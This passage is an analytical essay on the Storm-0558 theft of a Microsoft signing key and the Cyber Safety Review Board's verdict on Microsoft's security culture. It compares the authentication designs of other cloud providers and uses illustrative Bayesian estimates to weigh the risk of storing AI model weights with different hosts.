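Storm-0558 wanted to know how Microsoft's identity systems worked, and it was inside the corporate network two years before it used the signing key. Both facts are consistent with the group having stolen the key during that earlier intrusion. But Microsoft had no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions. No log shows the key leaving the network, and Microsoft has not found a copy of the key anywhere the engineer's account could reach. Microsoft told the board it connected the intrusions mainly because it knew of no other intrusion into its network by Storm-0558.

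That is weak support, because Microsoft did not notice the theft of the key when it happened and could have missed another intrusion too. The 2021 break-in remains a plausible explanation, and the public record contains no better one, but it has not been established.

### The crash-dump account

On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published a much more definite explanation. It wrote that its consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that the resulting crash dump, a copy of the program's memory saved to help engineers work out what went wrong, contained the signing key. It said the dump should have left out such secrets, but a race condition, a fault that depends on the exact timing of events, had left the key in.

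According to this explanation, Microsoft's systems did not detect the key in the dump, and staff moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. A credential scan there also missed the key. Storm-0558 then took over the engineer's account, which had access to the debugging environment. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs of the theft and called this the "most probable mechanism". It also announced that its technical investigation had concluded.

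Microsoft had worked out that the key could technically have leaked in a dump, but it had not found a dump containing the key. The company realised soon after publication that its account was inaccurate, and it admitted this to the board in an interview in November 2023. It was then considering a correction but had not decided when to issue one. After the board sent several written questions, Microsoft replied on 5 March 2024 that it would update the post soon. It did so on 12 March, 188 days after publishing the original and eight days before the date on the board's report.

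In the correction, Microsoft stated that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It explained that the race condition affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key could be in it. In September, the company had described moving dumps out of that environment as consistent with its standard process. It now said it had meant only that nothing prohibited the practice at the time, and added that its rules prohibit it today.

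Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still, as in September, that operational errors had let the key out of the secure environment and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account. But it had told the board that it no longer considered a crash dump more probable than other explanations. Its corrected post gives no evidence of how the key got from the secure environment to somewhere the account could access.

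Microsoft's later statements have not explained the theft either. When the company published its first progress report on its security programme in 2024, TechTarget reported that the investigation into the theft was continuing. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), released in April, described new protections for signing keys as a defence against the methods "that we suspect the actor used". The summary of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) covers the company's security work since then but does not explain the theft.

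### Whether the error was material

Early in the review, Microsoft told the board that the errors in its September post were "not material". Smith later told the House committee that nothing in the report had surprised him more than the uncorrected post. When he asked his staff about it, they explained that the theory had changed, but not in a way that gave anyone "useful or actionable information". Representative Clay Higgins did not accept this as a thoroughly honest answer, and Smith replied that he had made the same objection inside the company. He told another member that Microsoft had updated the post four times, which was "at least one time too few". The post shows one dated update, the March correction, so he may have been counting related posts.

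The staff were partly right, because the flaws were in Microsoft's systems and customers could not have repaired them whichever theory was true. But in the September post, Microsoft told customers it had corrected the faults that let the key into the dump and kept it from being detected there. Anyone who believed this would have concluded that Microsoft had found and closed the hackers' way in.

The board disagreed with Microsoft because it considered the loss of a key by unknown means far more serious than the loss itself, since the company cannot know whether it has fixed the weakness that the thieves used. If, for illustration, there is a 90% chance that Microsoft has closed the route they took, a customer who doesn't know the cause has to allow a 10% chance that it is still open, while one who believes Microsoft has found and fixed the cause will put that chance close to zero. This difference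 could affect what the customer stores with Microsoft and how closely it watches its account, even if it has nothing to repair.

Because Microsoft does not know how the key was stolen, it also does not know how much else was taken. The board noted that the hackers might have taken other keys and sensitive data. Microsoft replaced all its active consumer keys and rotated other signing keys, and it took the group's switch to phishing as a sign that the hackers had no usable keys left. That seems a fair inference about the summer of 2023, but it offers little assurance about later years if the hackers can still get in the same way.

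### What the board asked providers to disclose

Four of the board's recommendations cover what a provider should tell others after an incident. One of these, Recommendation 14, asks American cloud providers to report every suspected attack by a foreign state on their infrastructure or corporate systems to the US government, even where no law requires it. The recommendation does not mention customers, so a lab could still be told nothing about an attack on its provider.

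The report's fifteenth recommendation is that providers be open with customers and government agencies about what they know and do not know when they first investigate an incident. In June 2023 Microsoft delayed contacting CISA until it was more certain of the details. In September it presented a theory to the public with more confidence than its evidence justified. It would have avoided both mistakes by stating plainly what it did not know.

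The sixteenth recommendation asks providers to correct significant factual errors promptly once they discover them. It would cover the crash-dump post, but because it is limited to "significant" errors, a provider could still decide, as Microsoft did, that an error does not matter much. Smith told the House committee that Microsoft would act on the 16 recommendations he considered applicable to it. A customer that wants more than this promise could ask for a contractual deadline for corrections.

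Software companies normally list vulnerabilities in CVE, a public catalogue that numbers each one so that users know what to repair. Cloud providers do not always list flaws that they can fix without any action by their customers. In its seventeenth recommendation, the board asked them to list these too, and named the missing check in Microsoft's mail system as an example. Without such entries, a lab comparing hosts cannot tell whether a provider has few flaws or just discloses few.

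## What the board meant by an inadequate security culture

The Cyber Safety Review Board used "security culture", a term it did not define, for how people at a company decide when security conflicts with something else they want, such as a new feature, an uninterrupted service or more revenue. It judged Microsoft by a standard from the company's own past. In 2002, co-founder Bill Gates emailed all staff that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, security should come first. The board concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos".

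An inadequate security culture is different from a technical flaw or a single mistake. The missing issuer check in Microsoft's mail system was a technical flaw, and relying on the library to make that check was a mistake that careful developers at any company could make. But Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021 because it put reliable service ahead of fresh keys after a major outage, and its staff presumably knew what they were giving up. Adding the missing check would not change how the company makes the next such choice.

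### The seven grounds

The board based its verdict on seven grounds, which differ a good deal in what they can prove.

| Ground | What kind of ground it is | How much it reveals about culture |
|---|---|---|
| A cascade of avoidable errors let the intrusion succeed | Avoidable error, though some of the errors were decisions | A lot where Microsoft accepted a risk, little where developers slipped |
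| Microsoft relied on a customer to notice the intrusion | Avoidable error | Some, since Microsoft could have built an alarm |
| Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked | Pattern of decisions | A lot, if the comparison is fair |
| Microsoft let an acquired company's compromised laptop onto its network | Avoidable error | Little by itself |
| Microsoft was slow to correct a public statement it knew to be wrong | Honesty | A lot, since managers had months to decide |
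| Other state hackers broke into Microsoft in a case disclosed in January 2024 | Separate incident | Some, though the board did not investigate it |
| Microsoft's products are so important that it must meet the highest standards | Standard | Nothing, but it sets how good the culture has to be |

The pattern of decisions goes back well before 2021. Google's analysts linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. Those hackers looked for login systems' source code, the engineers who worked on it, and where companies kept the keys for login cookies. Security researchers also connect Storm-0558 to a 2011 break-in at RSA, where hackers stole secret keys used to generate sign-in codes for tens of millions of users. The board found that every other major cloud provider had worked to address this threat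 in its system design, while Microsoft had not sufficiently prioritized rebuilding its old systems.

The laptop is weaker evidence, because a careful company could also miss an infection on one engineer's computer. The board wrote only that the case "raises questions" about Microsoft's process. Microsoft told the board that it checks acquired companies for intruders "where applicable", depending on the risk and the terms of the deal. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later conceded to the House Committee on Homeland Security that these checks had an "inadequacy".

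Microsoft disclosed the separate incident in January 2024, while the board was still at work. It said that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had broken into highly sensitive corporate email accounts. The US government attributes the group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. In March, Microsoft said the hackers had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. Bennie Thompson told the House hearing that the hackers' tactics were unsophisticated, and that basic security tools would have stopped the attack if Microsoft had switched them on.

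The Midnight Blizzard intrusion gave the board a second case, with a different attacker and no known connection to the stolen key. The case was outside the board's remit, so the board could not establish whether similar decisions had led to it. The board also treated the intrusion as a sign that Microsoft had not yet put the necessary governance in place. That seems a little harsh, since Microsoft had announced its reform programme less than three months before it disclosed the intrusion.

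The board's standard for Microsoft's security depends on how important the company is. The board counted more than a billion customers, and Thompson put Microsoft's share of the federal government's productivity software at an estimated 85%. The same practices might be adequate at a firm that hosts email for a few hundred shops. Microsoft's culture could therefore be inadequate in the board's sense and still be no worse than an ordinary large company's. An AI lab would also want its host to meet a high standard, but its reason would be that it cannot undo a theft of its weights.

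### From preventable failures to a bad culture

The board gave several reasons for calling the intrusion "preventable". Microsoft would have retired the 2016 key before 2023 if it had rotated its keys, manually or automatically, or had alerts for ageing keys. A correct issuer check would have kept the hackers out of enterprise mail. An alarm for tokens that did not match Microsoft's own method of generating them would probably have let the company stop or detect the intrusion without outside help, and controls that other providers already had could have done the same.

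Most of these claims are convincing, because each describes something Microsoft could have done with existing technology. The claim about alerts is weaker. Microsoft already knew this key was due for retirement in March 2021, and postponed retiring it then. A team that had decided to stop rotating keys could easily have dismissed a reminder that they were getting old. The alert would have helped only if people at Microsoft took such warnings seriously, which the board doubted.

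The board wrote that any one of Microsoft's failings "might be understandable", but that together they showed that the company's controls, governance and security culture had failed. The fact that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion does not alone show that its culture was bad, since someone could have prevented almost any accident by acting differently.

This reasoning is good if the failings were independent. Suppose three things can go wrong with a signing system. Each has a 10% chance of happening at a company with a good security culture and a 50% chance at one with a bad culture. The chance of all three happening is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, at the good company and 0.5³, or 1 in 8, at the bad one. A single failure is only five times more likely at the bad company, so it is weak evidence of a bad culture, but all three together are 125 times more likely.

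### Objections to the inference

Some of the board's grounds overlap. Microsoft's lack of automated key rotation counts both as an avoidable error and as a missing control that other providers had. Microsoft also failed to notice the forged tokens partly because it lacked another such control. Without the repetition and the statement about Microsoft's importance, four distinct matters remain: the care of the signing system, the laptop, the late correction and Midnight Blizzard. The best defence of the board's conclusion is that these probably involved different people. Engineers looked after the keys, other staff vetted acquisitions, and senior managers and lawyers presumably had a say in the correction. If several parts of a company fall short in similar ways, its culture is a more likely explanation than one weak team.

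A second difficulty is that the board was investigating Microsoft because something had gone badly wrong there. In a company with so many systems, even a well-run one, some system will have bad luck. If the good company in the illustration had 1,000 independent systems, the chance of all three failures occurring in at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The bad company would almost certainly have such a case, so finding one would barely help to distinguish the two. But these failures happened in the system that signs access tokens, whose keys the board called "cryptographic crown jewels". Few of a company's systems matter as much, and a company with a good culture would protect those systems best.

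Hindsight may also have made the missed precautions look more obvious than they were. When Microsoft paused key rotation after the outage in 2021, the theft of a key was only a possibility, so the pause may well have seemed prudent. Nobody at Microsoft is known to have noticed the missing issuer check before the intrusion. But the board was partly holding Microsoft to the company's own plans to automate consumer key rotation and retire this key. A pause of a few weeks would be easy to defend, but Microsoft had still not resumed rotation about two years later.

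Storm-0558 might have beaten a company with a good culture too. The FBI and CISA judged the intrusion consistent with a highly sophisticated state group, although Mark Green, the House committee's chairman, insisted that it "was not sophisticated". Google was also a victim of a major intrusion, Operation Aurora. Smith noted in his written testimony that hackers had targeted Microsoft's network more than 80 million times in 18 months, during which the Chinese and Russian attacks got through. That ratio means little, because automated attempts take almost no effort. A stronger defence of Microsoft is that no company can expect to keep every state hacker out. But even if the attackers' skill explains the theft of the key, it doesn't explain why Microsoft stopped rotating its keys or took months to correct its public explanation.

 

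The board's inference about Microsoft's culture is reasonable where it rests on things Microsoft controlled, but the board offered little direct evidence for it. The board wrote that the culture "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management", but it published no budgets, pay rules or internal messages that show anyone making that choice.

### What former employees told ProPublica

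In an investigation published on 13 June 2024, the day of Smith's testimony, ProPublica reported insiders' accounts of such choices. It centres on Andrew Harris, a security specialist who worked at Microsoft from 2014 to 2020. Harris had found a weakness in Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft software that lets employees sign in once to use both their employer's servers and cloud services. A hacker who broke into the employer's server could copy a private key from it and forge tokens for the employer's cloud accounts. Storm-0558 later used a similar method, but with one of Microsoft's own keys, which gave access to many customers' accounts.

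Harris said that Microsoft's Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws need fixing, declined to act because a hacker would first have to break into the customer's server. He then asked product managers to tell customers to switch off the single sign-on feature until Microsoft had a lasting fix. By his account, they agreed that the problem was huge but not that they should fix it quickly. One manager feared that a warning would alert hackers, and that switching off the feature would stop federal employees from using their smart cards to reach cloud services and force them to sign in a second time. Harris recalled that the manager also worried about a Pentagon contract worth billions and an advantage over Okta, a competitor, and called the outcome "a business decision, not a technical one".

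Outside security firms also warned of the flaw. CyberArk described it publicly in 2017, and Mandiant demonstrated it in 2019, according to ProPublica. Russian hackers then used it in the SolarWinds campaign, discovered in 2020, to steal data from federal agencies, including the one that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

Nate Warfield, another former employee, who joined the response centre in 2016, said that people in Microsoft's cloud division were promoted for new features, not for fixing security bugs. Dustin Childs, who had worked at the centre earlier, said that staff learned to look for ways to mark a report "won't fix" because they were short of resources.

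These accounts are closer to direct evidence of culture than anything the board published, but they have weaknesses. Harris now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor, and the managers he named did not return ProPublica's calls, though three former colleagues, speaking anonymously, remembered him complaining about the decision at the time. His remedy would also have inconvenienced customers, so a manager could have rejected it in good faith. Microsoft did not dispute the findings, but said that its assessment had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. The board did not rely on this case, which involves a different product and an earlier period, so it supports the verdict independently.

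### The board's remedy and Microsoft's answer

The board's first two recommendations concern management, which fits its finding about culture. In the first, the board asks Microsoft's chief executive and directors to focus on the problem themselves, publish a plan with specific timelines for security reforms across all products, and hold leaders at every level accountable for it. In the second, it asks the company's leaders to consider giving new features lower priority until they have made substantial security improvements.

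Smith told the House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every finding. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) describes him as accepting responsibility at times but also deflecting criticism, and the transcript supports this. When Representative Robert Menendez asked whether Microsoft had drifted from the security-first culture of Gates's email, Smith answered "No", contradicting the board's conclusion. He thought the company had instead hired so many security experts that other employees relied on them alone.

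The idea that employees left security to specialists fits the mail developers, who trusted someone else's library to do a security check. It does not explain why Microsoft stopped rotating keys, because the people who run a signing system can hardly regard security as somebody else's job. If employees did leave security to specialists, the remedy is to make it part of everyone's work, but if managers ranked it too low, they have to give up some features or revenue.

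Representative Laurel Lee asked Smith whether Microsoft was doing that. He replied that the company had moved people to security work and that other projects may have slowed or stopped, but he was not aware of any change to its revenue projections. Thompson noted that Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that stores regular snapshots of a user's screen, in May 2024, the same month it committed to making security its top priority. Microsoft revised its plans for Recall before launch, after privacy and security experts raised concerns.

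Smith also announced that, from July 2024, security would determine a third of the individual performance part of the annual bonus for Microsoft's 16 most senior people. When Representative Seth Magaziner asked how much that part was worth, Smith guessed 15% to 20% of cash pay, and a much smaller percentage of total pay, which includes shares. A third of that is about 5% to 7% of cash pay. Magaziner suggested that Microsoft should be able to take bonuses back, since a security lapse may stay hidden for years. The consequences of the halt in key rotation, for example, appeared two years later.

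Smith said he had not had time to read ProPublica's story, though the outlet had sent Microsoft detailed questions nearly two weeks earlier. He argued that the flaw lay in an industry-wide standard and that the Russian hackers had first entered through another company's product. He did not challenge the facts in the board's report. His main complaint was that the board should probably not include people who work for competitors of the company under review. Magaziner pointed out that those members had recused themselves.

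The security specialist Bruce Schneier called the intrusion a serious attack and quoted the board's verdict in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier on Security, 2024). The trade press reported the criticism of Microsoft's candour as well as its culture, as in ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*. Nick DiCola, one of Harris's former bosses at Microsoft, who now works for the security firm Zero Networks, told ProPublica that publicly traded technology giants are driven by their share price and do not always do what is right for the customer. If he is right, Amazon, Google and Oracle face the same pressure.

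## Whether the finding extends to other hosts

A lab could draw opposite conclusions about Amazon, Google and Oracle from the report's findings on Microsoft. It might decide that all large cloud providers neglect security, because they sell similar services under similar commercial pressure, and Microsoft happened to be the one that hackers exposed. Or it might decide that Microsoft was the exception, because its rivals had already built defences that it lacked.

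*Cloud Un-Cover* (Hamin, Herr and Rogers, 2024) argued that the missing controls at Microsoft were a sign of an industry-wide problem "rather than an isolated culture issue". It cited Sisense, a business analytics company. In April 2024, a hacker stole the credentials Sisense used to reach its customers' data and broke into some of those customers' systems. The security company Duo also thought most of the problems behind the Microsoft intrusion were not unique to Microsoft.

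Sisense is a poor stand-in for Amazon or Google, which are far larger and run a different kind of business. The Cyber Safety Review Board's findings are better evidence that the problems are industry-wide. It found that some cloud providers had been slow to adopt newer standards for protecting sign-ins, and that Microsoft was not the only one to charge extra for detailed logs. It also found that the government's security rules for cloud services did not consistently require sound management of signing keys, so a provider could manage its keys badly and still comply.

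The board also supplied the main evidence that Microsoft was an exception, writing that all the other major providers had worked to address key theft in their designs. Its chair, Robert Silvers, was a little more cautious in a podcast interview, *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024), saying that "many of the large" American providers had learned from the 2009 Aurora attacks and built their identity systems to prevent this kind of intrusion. CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* made the same point, based on the report, under the subheading "Trailing Other Cloud Providers".

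Both views could be partly right. Microsoft's rivals may be much better at rejecting forged tokens but have the same faults in logging, so a lab needs to know which parts of security they handle better.

### How Google, Amazon and Oracle recognise their customers

Google rebuilt its defences after the Aurora hackers broke into its network. It stopped trusting computers just because they were on the company network, and it now requires all employees to use physical security keys to reach its systems. For user accounts, it came to rely as much as possible on stateful tokens.

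Google's *A more secure alternative*, a white paper from May 2024, describes how this works. When someone signs in, Google's identity service issues a credential, such as a cookie, and records it. The user's device sends this credential with every later request. The mail service passes it to the identity service, which looks for it in the list of valid credentials. If it is there, the identity service returns a short-lived ticket, which the mail service uses to fetch the user's messages from other Google systems. The ticket works only inside Google's production network.

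A thief with a stolen Google key could perhaps forge a convincing credential, as Storm-0558 did with Microsoft's key, but Google's database would have no record of it. Google claims that external attackers cannot use stolen keys directly to reach users' data. That claim does not cover an intruder inside the production network, where the tickets work. Google also still has some stateless tokens, which carry their own proof of validity, though it has shortened how long they last.

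Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, uses a method called Signature Version 4, or SigV4, in which the customer's software signs each request separately. When a lab's software asks Amazon's storage service for a file of weights, it joins selected parts of the request into a string of text. According to AWS, the software signs this text with a temporary key derived from the lab's secret access key.

The derivation uses HMAC, a standard function that combines a key and a text into a number that nobody can calculate without the key. Apart from some fixed labels, k₁ = HMAC(secret key, date), k₂ = HMAC(k₁, region), k₃ = HMAC(k₂, service), and the signature is HMAC(k₃, request). AWS repeats the calculation and grants the request only if the signatures match and the customer has permission.

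A thief who intercepts a signed request can at most repeat it. A thief who steals the temporary key can act as the user in one service and one region for one day. A thief who steals the secret access key can act as the user until someone cancels the key, but cannot get into another customer's account. Both keys give far less access than the one Storm-0558 stole.

To repeat the calculation, Amazon must be able to derive the same temporary key, so it must hold, or be able to reach, secret material for all its customers. A thief who copied that material could presumably sign requests as any of them. SigV4 protects customers well from the theft of a single key, but its security still depends on how well Amazon guards this central store, which the board did not describe.

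Oracle requires each customer's tenancy to have its own key pair, and the customer signs requests with the private key. Oracle needs only the public key to check the signature, so a thief who copied Oracle's list of public keys could not use them to sign requests. An intruder with enough control over Oracle's systems might instead add a new public key to a customer's account and sign with the matching private key.

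Google is the closest comparison to Microsoft, since both companies offer email to people who sign in through a browser. In the board's examples from Amazon and Oracle, software holds a key and can sign every request, which is harder to arrange for someone reading webmail. The board acknowledged that providers have different customers and should choose different designs. For an AI lab, though, the Amazon and Oracle examples may be more relevant, because the software that loads weights onto rented machines also makes requests that it can sign with a key.

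All these designs help a provider tell whether a request comes from the customer, so they offer little protection against an employee who already has access to the provider's machines. Better tokens would not have stopped the engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design, a case that Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on security for AI labs, noted in *Security* (Thiergart, 2025).

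### The evidence behind the comparison

The only source the Cyber Safety Review Board cited for each rival's design was its own meeting with that company. The board also relied heavily on Microsoft's own account, but Microsoft was mostly admitting faults, and the State Department and CISA could check parts of that account against logs and experiments. Google, Amazon and Oracle were describing their strengths, and the board had no recent intrusion at any of them to check their descriptions against.

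Outsiders can check some of the descriptions more easily than others. Amazon publishes instructions for SigV4 because customers need them to write working software, so there is little doubt about the basic design. Google's database of credentials is internal, and outsiders have to rely on Google's own account of how many services use it.

The board may also have compared Microsoft with a standard that no single provider met. Its eight recommended mechanisms came from different providers, and a rival could have had only two of them. The board would still be right that other providers had controls Microsoft lacked, but that wouldn't show that any one of them was better overall.

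The board seems to have properly handled the risk that members with ties to Microsoft's rivals would make the comparison unfair. Its regular deputy chair, Heather Adkins, is a security executive at Google. Silvers told Pell and colleagues that she stepped aside because Google competes directly with Microsoft, and that "a handful" of other members also stepped aside. A board official told reporters that the members who sat out had conflicting financial or employment ties, according to Axios' *Government board pins China hack on Microsoft’s 'inadequate' cybersecurity strategies* (2024). Neither Adkins nor Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks is on the list of participants. Industrial Cyber's *DHS, CISA announce changes to Cyber Safety Review Board membership* reported that Whitmore was among the members leaving in May 2024.

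Dmitri Alperovitch replaced Adkins as deputy chair for the review. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software, but by then he ran a think tank. Silvers said that all members had to disclose their assets and sources of income. CrowdStrike is not a cloud host, so a bias in its favour would not explain why the board praised Google, Amazon and Oracle.

Recusal kept Google's executive out of the deliberations, but Google could still influence the evidence. In *CSRB report highlights the need for new approaches* (Manfra and Snyder, 2024), two Google employees wrote that the company had given the board previously undisclosed details of its response to Aurora. They also used the post to offer favourable prices to government customers who moved to Google's office software. Axios' *Google tries to win over Microsoft's government cyber business* (2024) reported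 that competitors had been lining up to criticise Microsoft since the board published its findings. Google's account may be accurate, but its commercial interest is a reason to want someone else to check it.

The board had planned for such checks. Its seventh recommendation was that CISA confirm each year which practices the major providers to the government had adopted, and publish the results. Silvers said CISA was "going to" do this. Providers could refuse to take part, but CISA would publish the refusal.

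CISA's later account is more modest. In *Securing Core Cloud Identity Infrastructure*, Romans, a CISA official, described a meeting where about 50 experts from government and industry, including staff from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, discussed how to protect identity systems. Romans wrote that providers' measures have "varying degrees of robustness", and that complexity and cost discourage providers from adopting stateful tokens. He did not say which providers had stronger measures. His account suggests that not all providers had adopted Google's approach yet, which casts some doubt on the idea that only Microsoft was behind.

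Ordinary audits cannot fully replace the checks that the board wanted. Microsoft was selling email to federal agencies under FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. Hamin and colleagues criticised the board for not asking how that scheme had missed the flaws. According to the Washington Examiner's *Biden officials who backed Microsoft software breached by China*, federal auditors also saw a potential conflict of interest in the approval of one of Microsoft's government clouds, because Microsoft had paid the outside assessors. Microsoft replied that the assessors had complied with industry standards. If such an audit can miss serious faults at Microsoft, a clean audit of a rival is also weak evidence that the rival is secure.

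The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that a single stolen signing key would have done less damage at Google, Amazon or Oracle in 2023. It is much weaker evidence that these companies handle other risks well, including those that matter only to customers protecting model weights.

### What silence about a provider is worth

No government board has published a comparable report on Amazon, Google or Oracle. A lab can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much that should reassure it. The numbers that follow are invented, so only their pattern matters.

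Suppose the lab initially estimates a 30% chance that a provider's controls are weak. Suppose also that a provider with weak controls has a 20% chance of receiving a damning report, and that one with strong controls has a 2% chance, because even a good company can have a bad incident. Among 1,000 such providers, 300 would have weak controls, and 60 of these would receive a damning report, along with 14 of the 700 with strong controls. Controls would therefore be weak at 60 of the 74 providers with a report (about 81%), compared with 240 of the 926 without one (about 26%).

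A damning report raises the lab's estimate of the chance that a provider is weak from 30% to 81%. The absence of one lowers it only to 26%, because four out of five weak providers never get such a report.

The true chance of a report may well have been below 20%. Someone first has to notice an intrusion, and at Microsoft this took a customer with a premium log and its own detection rules. The Secretary of Homeland Security or the director of CISA then has to choose the case for review. The board had no full-time staff or dedicated funding, according to ProPublica, and never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, though the White House had told it to. Only one of the board's three reviews dealt with a cloud provider.

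The provider also has to cooperate. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the House hearing that the next company the board invited might be less willing to share everything, Federal News Network reported. He had an obvious interest in discouraging harsh reports, but he may be right. The board could not force a company to give evidence, and there has been no board since January 2025. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quoted the memo dismissing the members, which cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources".

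Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them drive the result.

| Assumption changed | Chance of weak controls after a damning report | Chance after no report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 26% |
| The lab starts at 10% instead of 30% | 53% | 8% |
| Strong providers get a report 10% of the time | 46% | 28% |
| Weak providers get a report 80% of the time | 94% | 8% |
| Nobody writes reports | Does not arise | 30% |

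The strength of a damning report as evidence against a provider depends mostly on how often strong providers receive one. If they often do, through bad luck or an overzealous board, a report is much weaker evidence. The absence of a report is reassuring only if weak providers usually get caught, and it provides no information of this kind if there is no board to write one.

These figures treat each provider separately, but Hamin and colleagues think the providers share a problem. Suppose the industry is equally likely to be careless, with half of all providers weak, or careful, with a tenth of them weak. The starting chance that any one provider is weak is still 30%. The report on Microsoft raises the chance of a careless industry from 50% to about 74%, which raises the chance that a given rival is weak to about 40%. The lack of a report on that rival lowers it to 35%.

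The rivals' own accounts of their designs should further lower the chance that the rival is weak. If a strong provider would impress the board 90% of the time and a weak one 60% of the time, that chance falls from 35% to about 26%, which leaves the lab slightly more confident in the rival than before it read the report. If the lab thought that weak providers could describe their systems just as impressively, the chance would stay at 35% and the lab would be slightly less confident than before it read the report. The choice between the two views of the report depends largely on how far the lab believes what the rivals told the board.

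### Smaller clouds and labs' own data centres

A lab that distrusts all the hyperscalers could rent from a smaller AI-chip specialist, such as CoreWeave, or from a newcomer like Volta. No damning government report has been written about these companies, but that is even weaker evidence of good security than it is for Amazon, because none of the 20 organisations that briefed the board specialised in renting out AI chips. The yearly check the board proposed would have covered only major providers that serve the US government.

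Smaller clouds likely have some advantages. Thiergart argued that complexity gives attackers more ways in, and a company that mainly rents out machines can have a much simpler system than one that also runs email for a billion people. A cloud without consumer accounts would have no reason to mix consumer and enterprise keys, as Microsoft did. A small cloud also has fewer tenants, so a stolen key would normally give an attacker access to less.

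This last advantage is little use to a tenant that hackers are targeting. Once a leading lab puts its weights in a small cloud, that cloud becomes a target for state hackers, and perhaps lacks the staff or experience to resist them. Google redesigned its identity system after a major intrusion by a Chinese group. A cloud company that launched this year has had no time to learn from such an attack, and a lab should want to see the company's defences tested before trusting it with a frontier model.

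The lab's remaining option is to run its own data centre. It would have no outside provider and no other tenants, and could log every access to its weights itself. But it would also have to build its own identity system, store the signing keys and keep replacing them, which Microsoft failed to do despite having far more engineers. How well a lab would manage this depends on its own security.

Informal outside estimates suggest that the frontier labs were not ready for an attacker like Storm-0558. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five security levels for AI developers. A lab at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and rogue employees, while one at the fourth can probably stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing the second level and moving to the third, with some much lower.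 She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the frontier labs at roughly the third level.

The essay lists several lapses at Anthropic in 2026. In March, a misconfigured content system revealed information about the company's Mythos Preview model before its planned announcement, and Anthropic later exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through access that the company had given to a contractor.

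None of these incidents is known to have exposed model weights. The group that reached Mythos Preview could use the model, but Anthropic could cut off that access, which it could not do if the group had a copy. A lab may also guard its weights much more carefully than its products' source code. Still, outsiders got in through the contractor's access, and moving the weights to Anthropic's own building would not have prevented that.

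This list does not show that Anthropic is less secure than other labs. The essay also mentions a hacker who gained access to OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. As with cloud providers, labs with fewer known incidents may simply have had fewer that became public.

Self-hosting makes sense if the lab can run the machines more securely than its provider does. The lab's own staff and contractors are a risk in either case, because they need some access to the weights. Leaving a cloud provider removes the provider's weaknesses but adds any that the lab introduces by doing the same work itself. For a lab at the third level that rents from Google or Amazon, the move could easily make the weights less secure. Self-hosting looks better if the current host has a known record of neglect, provided the lab has time to build the necessary systems.

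### Adding up several hosts

Large labs keep their weights with several hosts, some of which are probably riskier than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab uses three hosts, and the chances of someone stealing the weights from them in a given year are 1%, 1% and 3%. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three copies stay safe is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 95.1%, which leaves about a 4.9% chance that at least one copy is stolen.

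Also storing weights with safer hosts does not reduce the risk from the riskiest one. If the lab removes its weights from the riskiest host, the total risk falls from 4.9% to 2.0%. If it removes them from one of the safer hosts instead, the total falls only to 4.0%.

The risks are probably not independent. The same hackers may attack all three hosts, and one stolen employee account might give access to the weights at each of them. But this has a limited effect on the total risk, which must be between 3%, the risk at the worst host alone, and 5%, the sum of all three, however the risks are related. A mistake in estimating one host's risk could easily change the total more.

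Suppose a host with weak controls has a 3% yearly risk of theft and one with strong controls has a 1% risk. By the estimates from Bayes' rule, a host with a damning report has an 81% chance of having weak controls, so its average risk is about 2.6%. A host with no report has a 26% chance of having weak controls, so its average risk is about 1.5%. A lab that moved its weights from the first host to the second would cut its yearly risk by about 1.1 percentage points. If it kept copies at both, the two risks would add up to about 4.1%.

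## Whether the finding still holds in 2026

By December 2026, the Cyber Safety Review Board's verdict on Microsoft's security culture was more than two and a half years old. A company can add a missing token check within weeks, as Microsoft did in July 2023. Changing how staff weigh security against other aims usually takes longer, because it depends on whom the company promotes and which projects its managers are willing to delay. The Board's verdict should therefore stay accurate for longer than a finding about a single flaw, but it still goes out of date.

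Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a damning report raises the chance that a provider has weak controls from 30% to 81%, and that each year 21% of weak providers become strong and 9% of strong ones become weak, which keeps the overall share of weak providers at 30%. The chance that the provider is weak t years after the report is then 30% + 51% × 0.7ᵗ, or 66% after one year and about 49% after 2.7 years, the age of the board's report in December 2026. If providers changed only a third as often, the chance after 2.7 years would still be 68%.

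Nobody knows the true rates, so a lab has to look at what Microsoft has done since 2024. Evidence is useful if it would look different at a reformed company than at an unreformed one. Progress reports are weak evidence because either company would publish encouraging ones. Flaws that outsiders find, controls that outsiders can check and choices that cost the company money are more informative.

### What Microsoft has rebuilt

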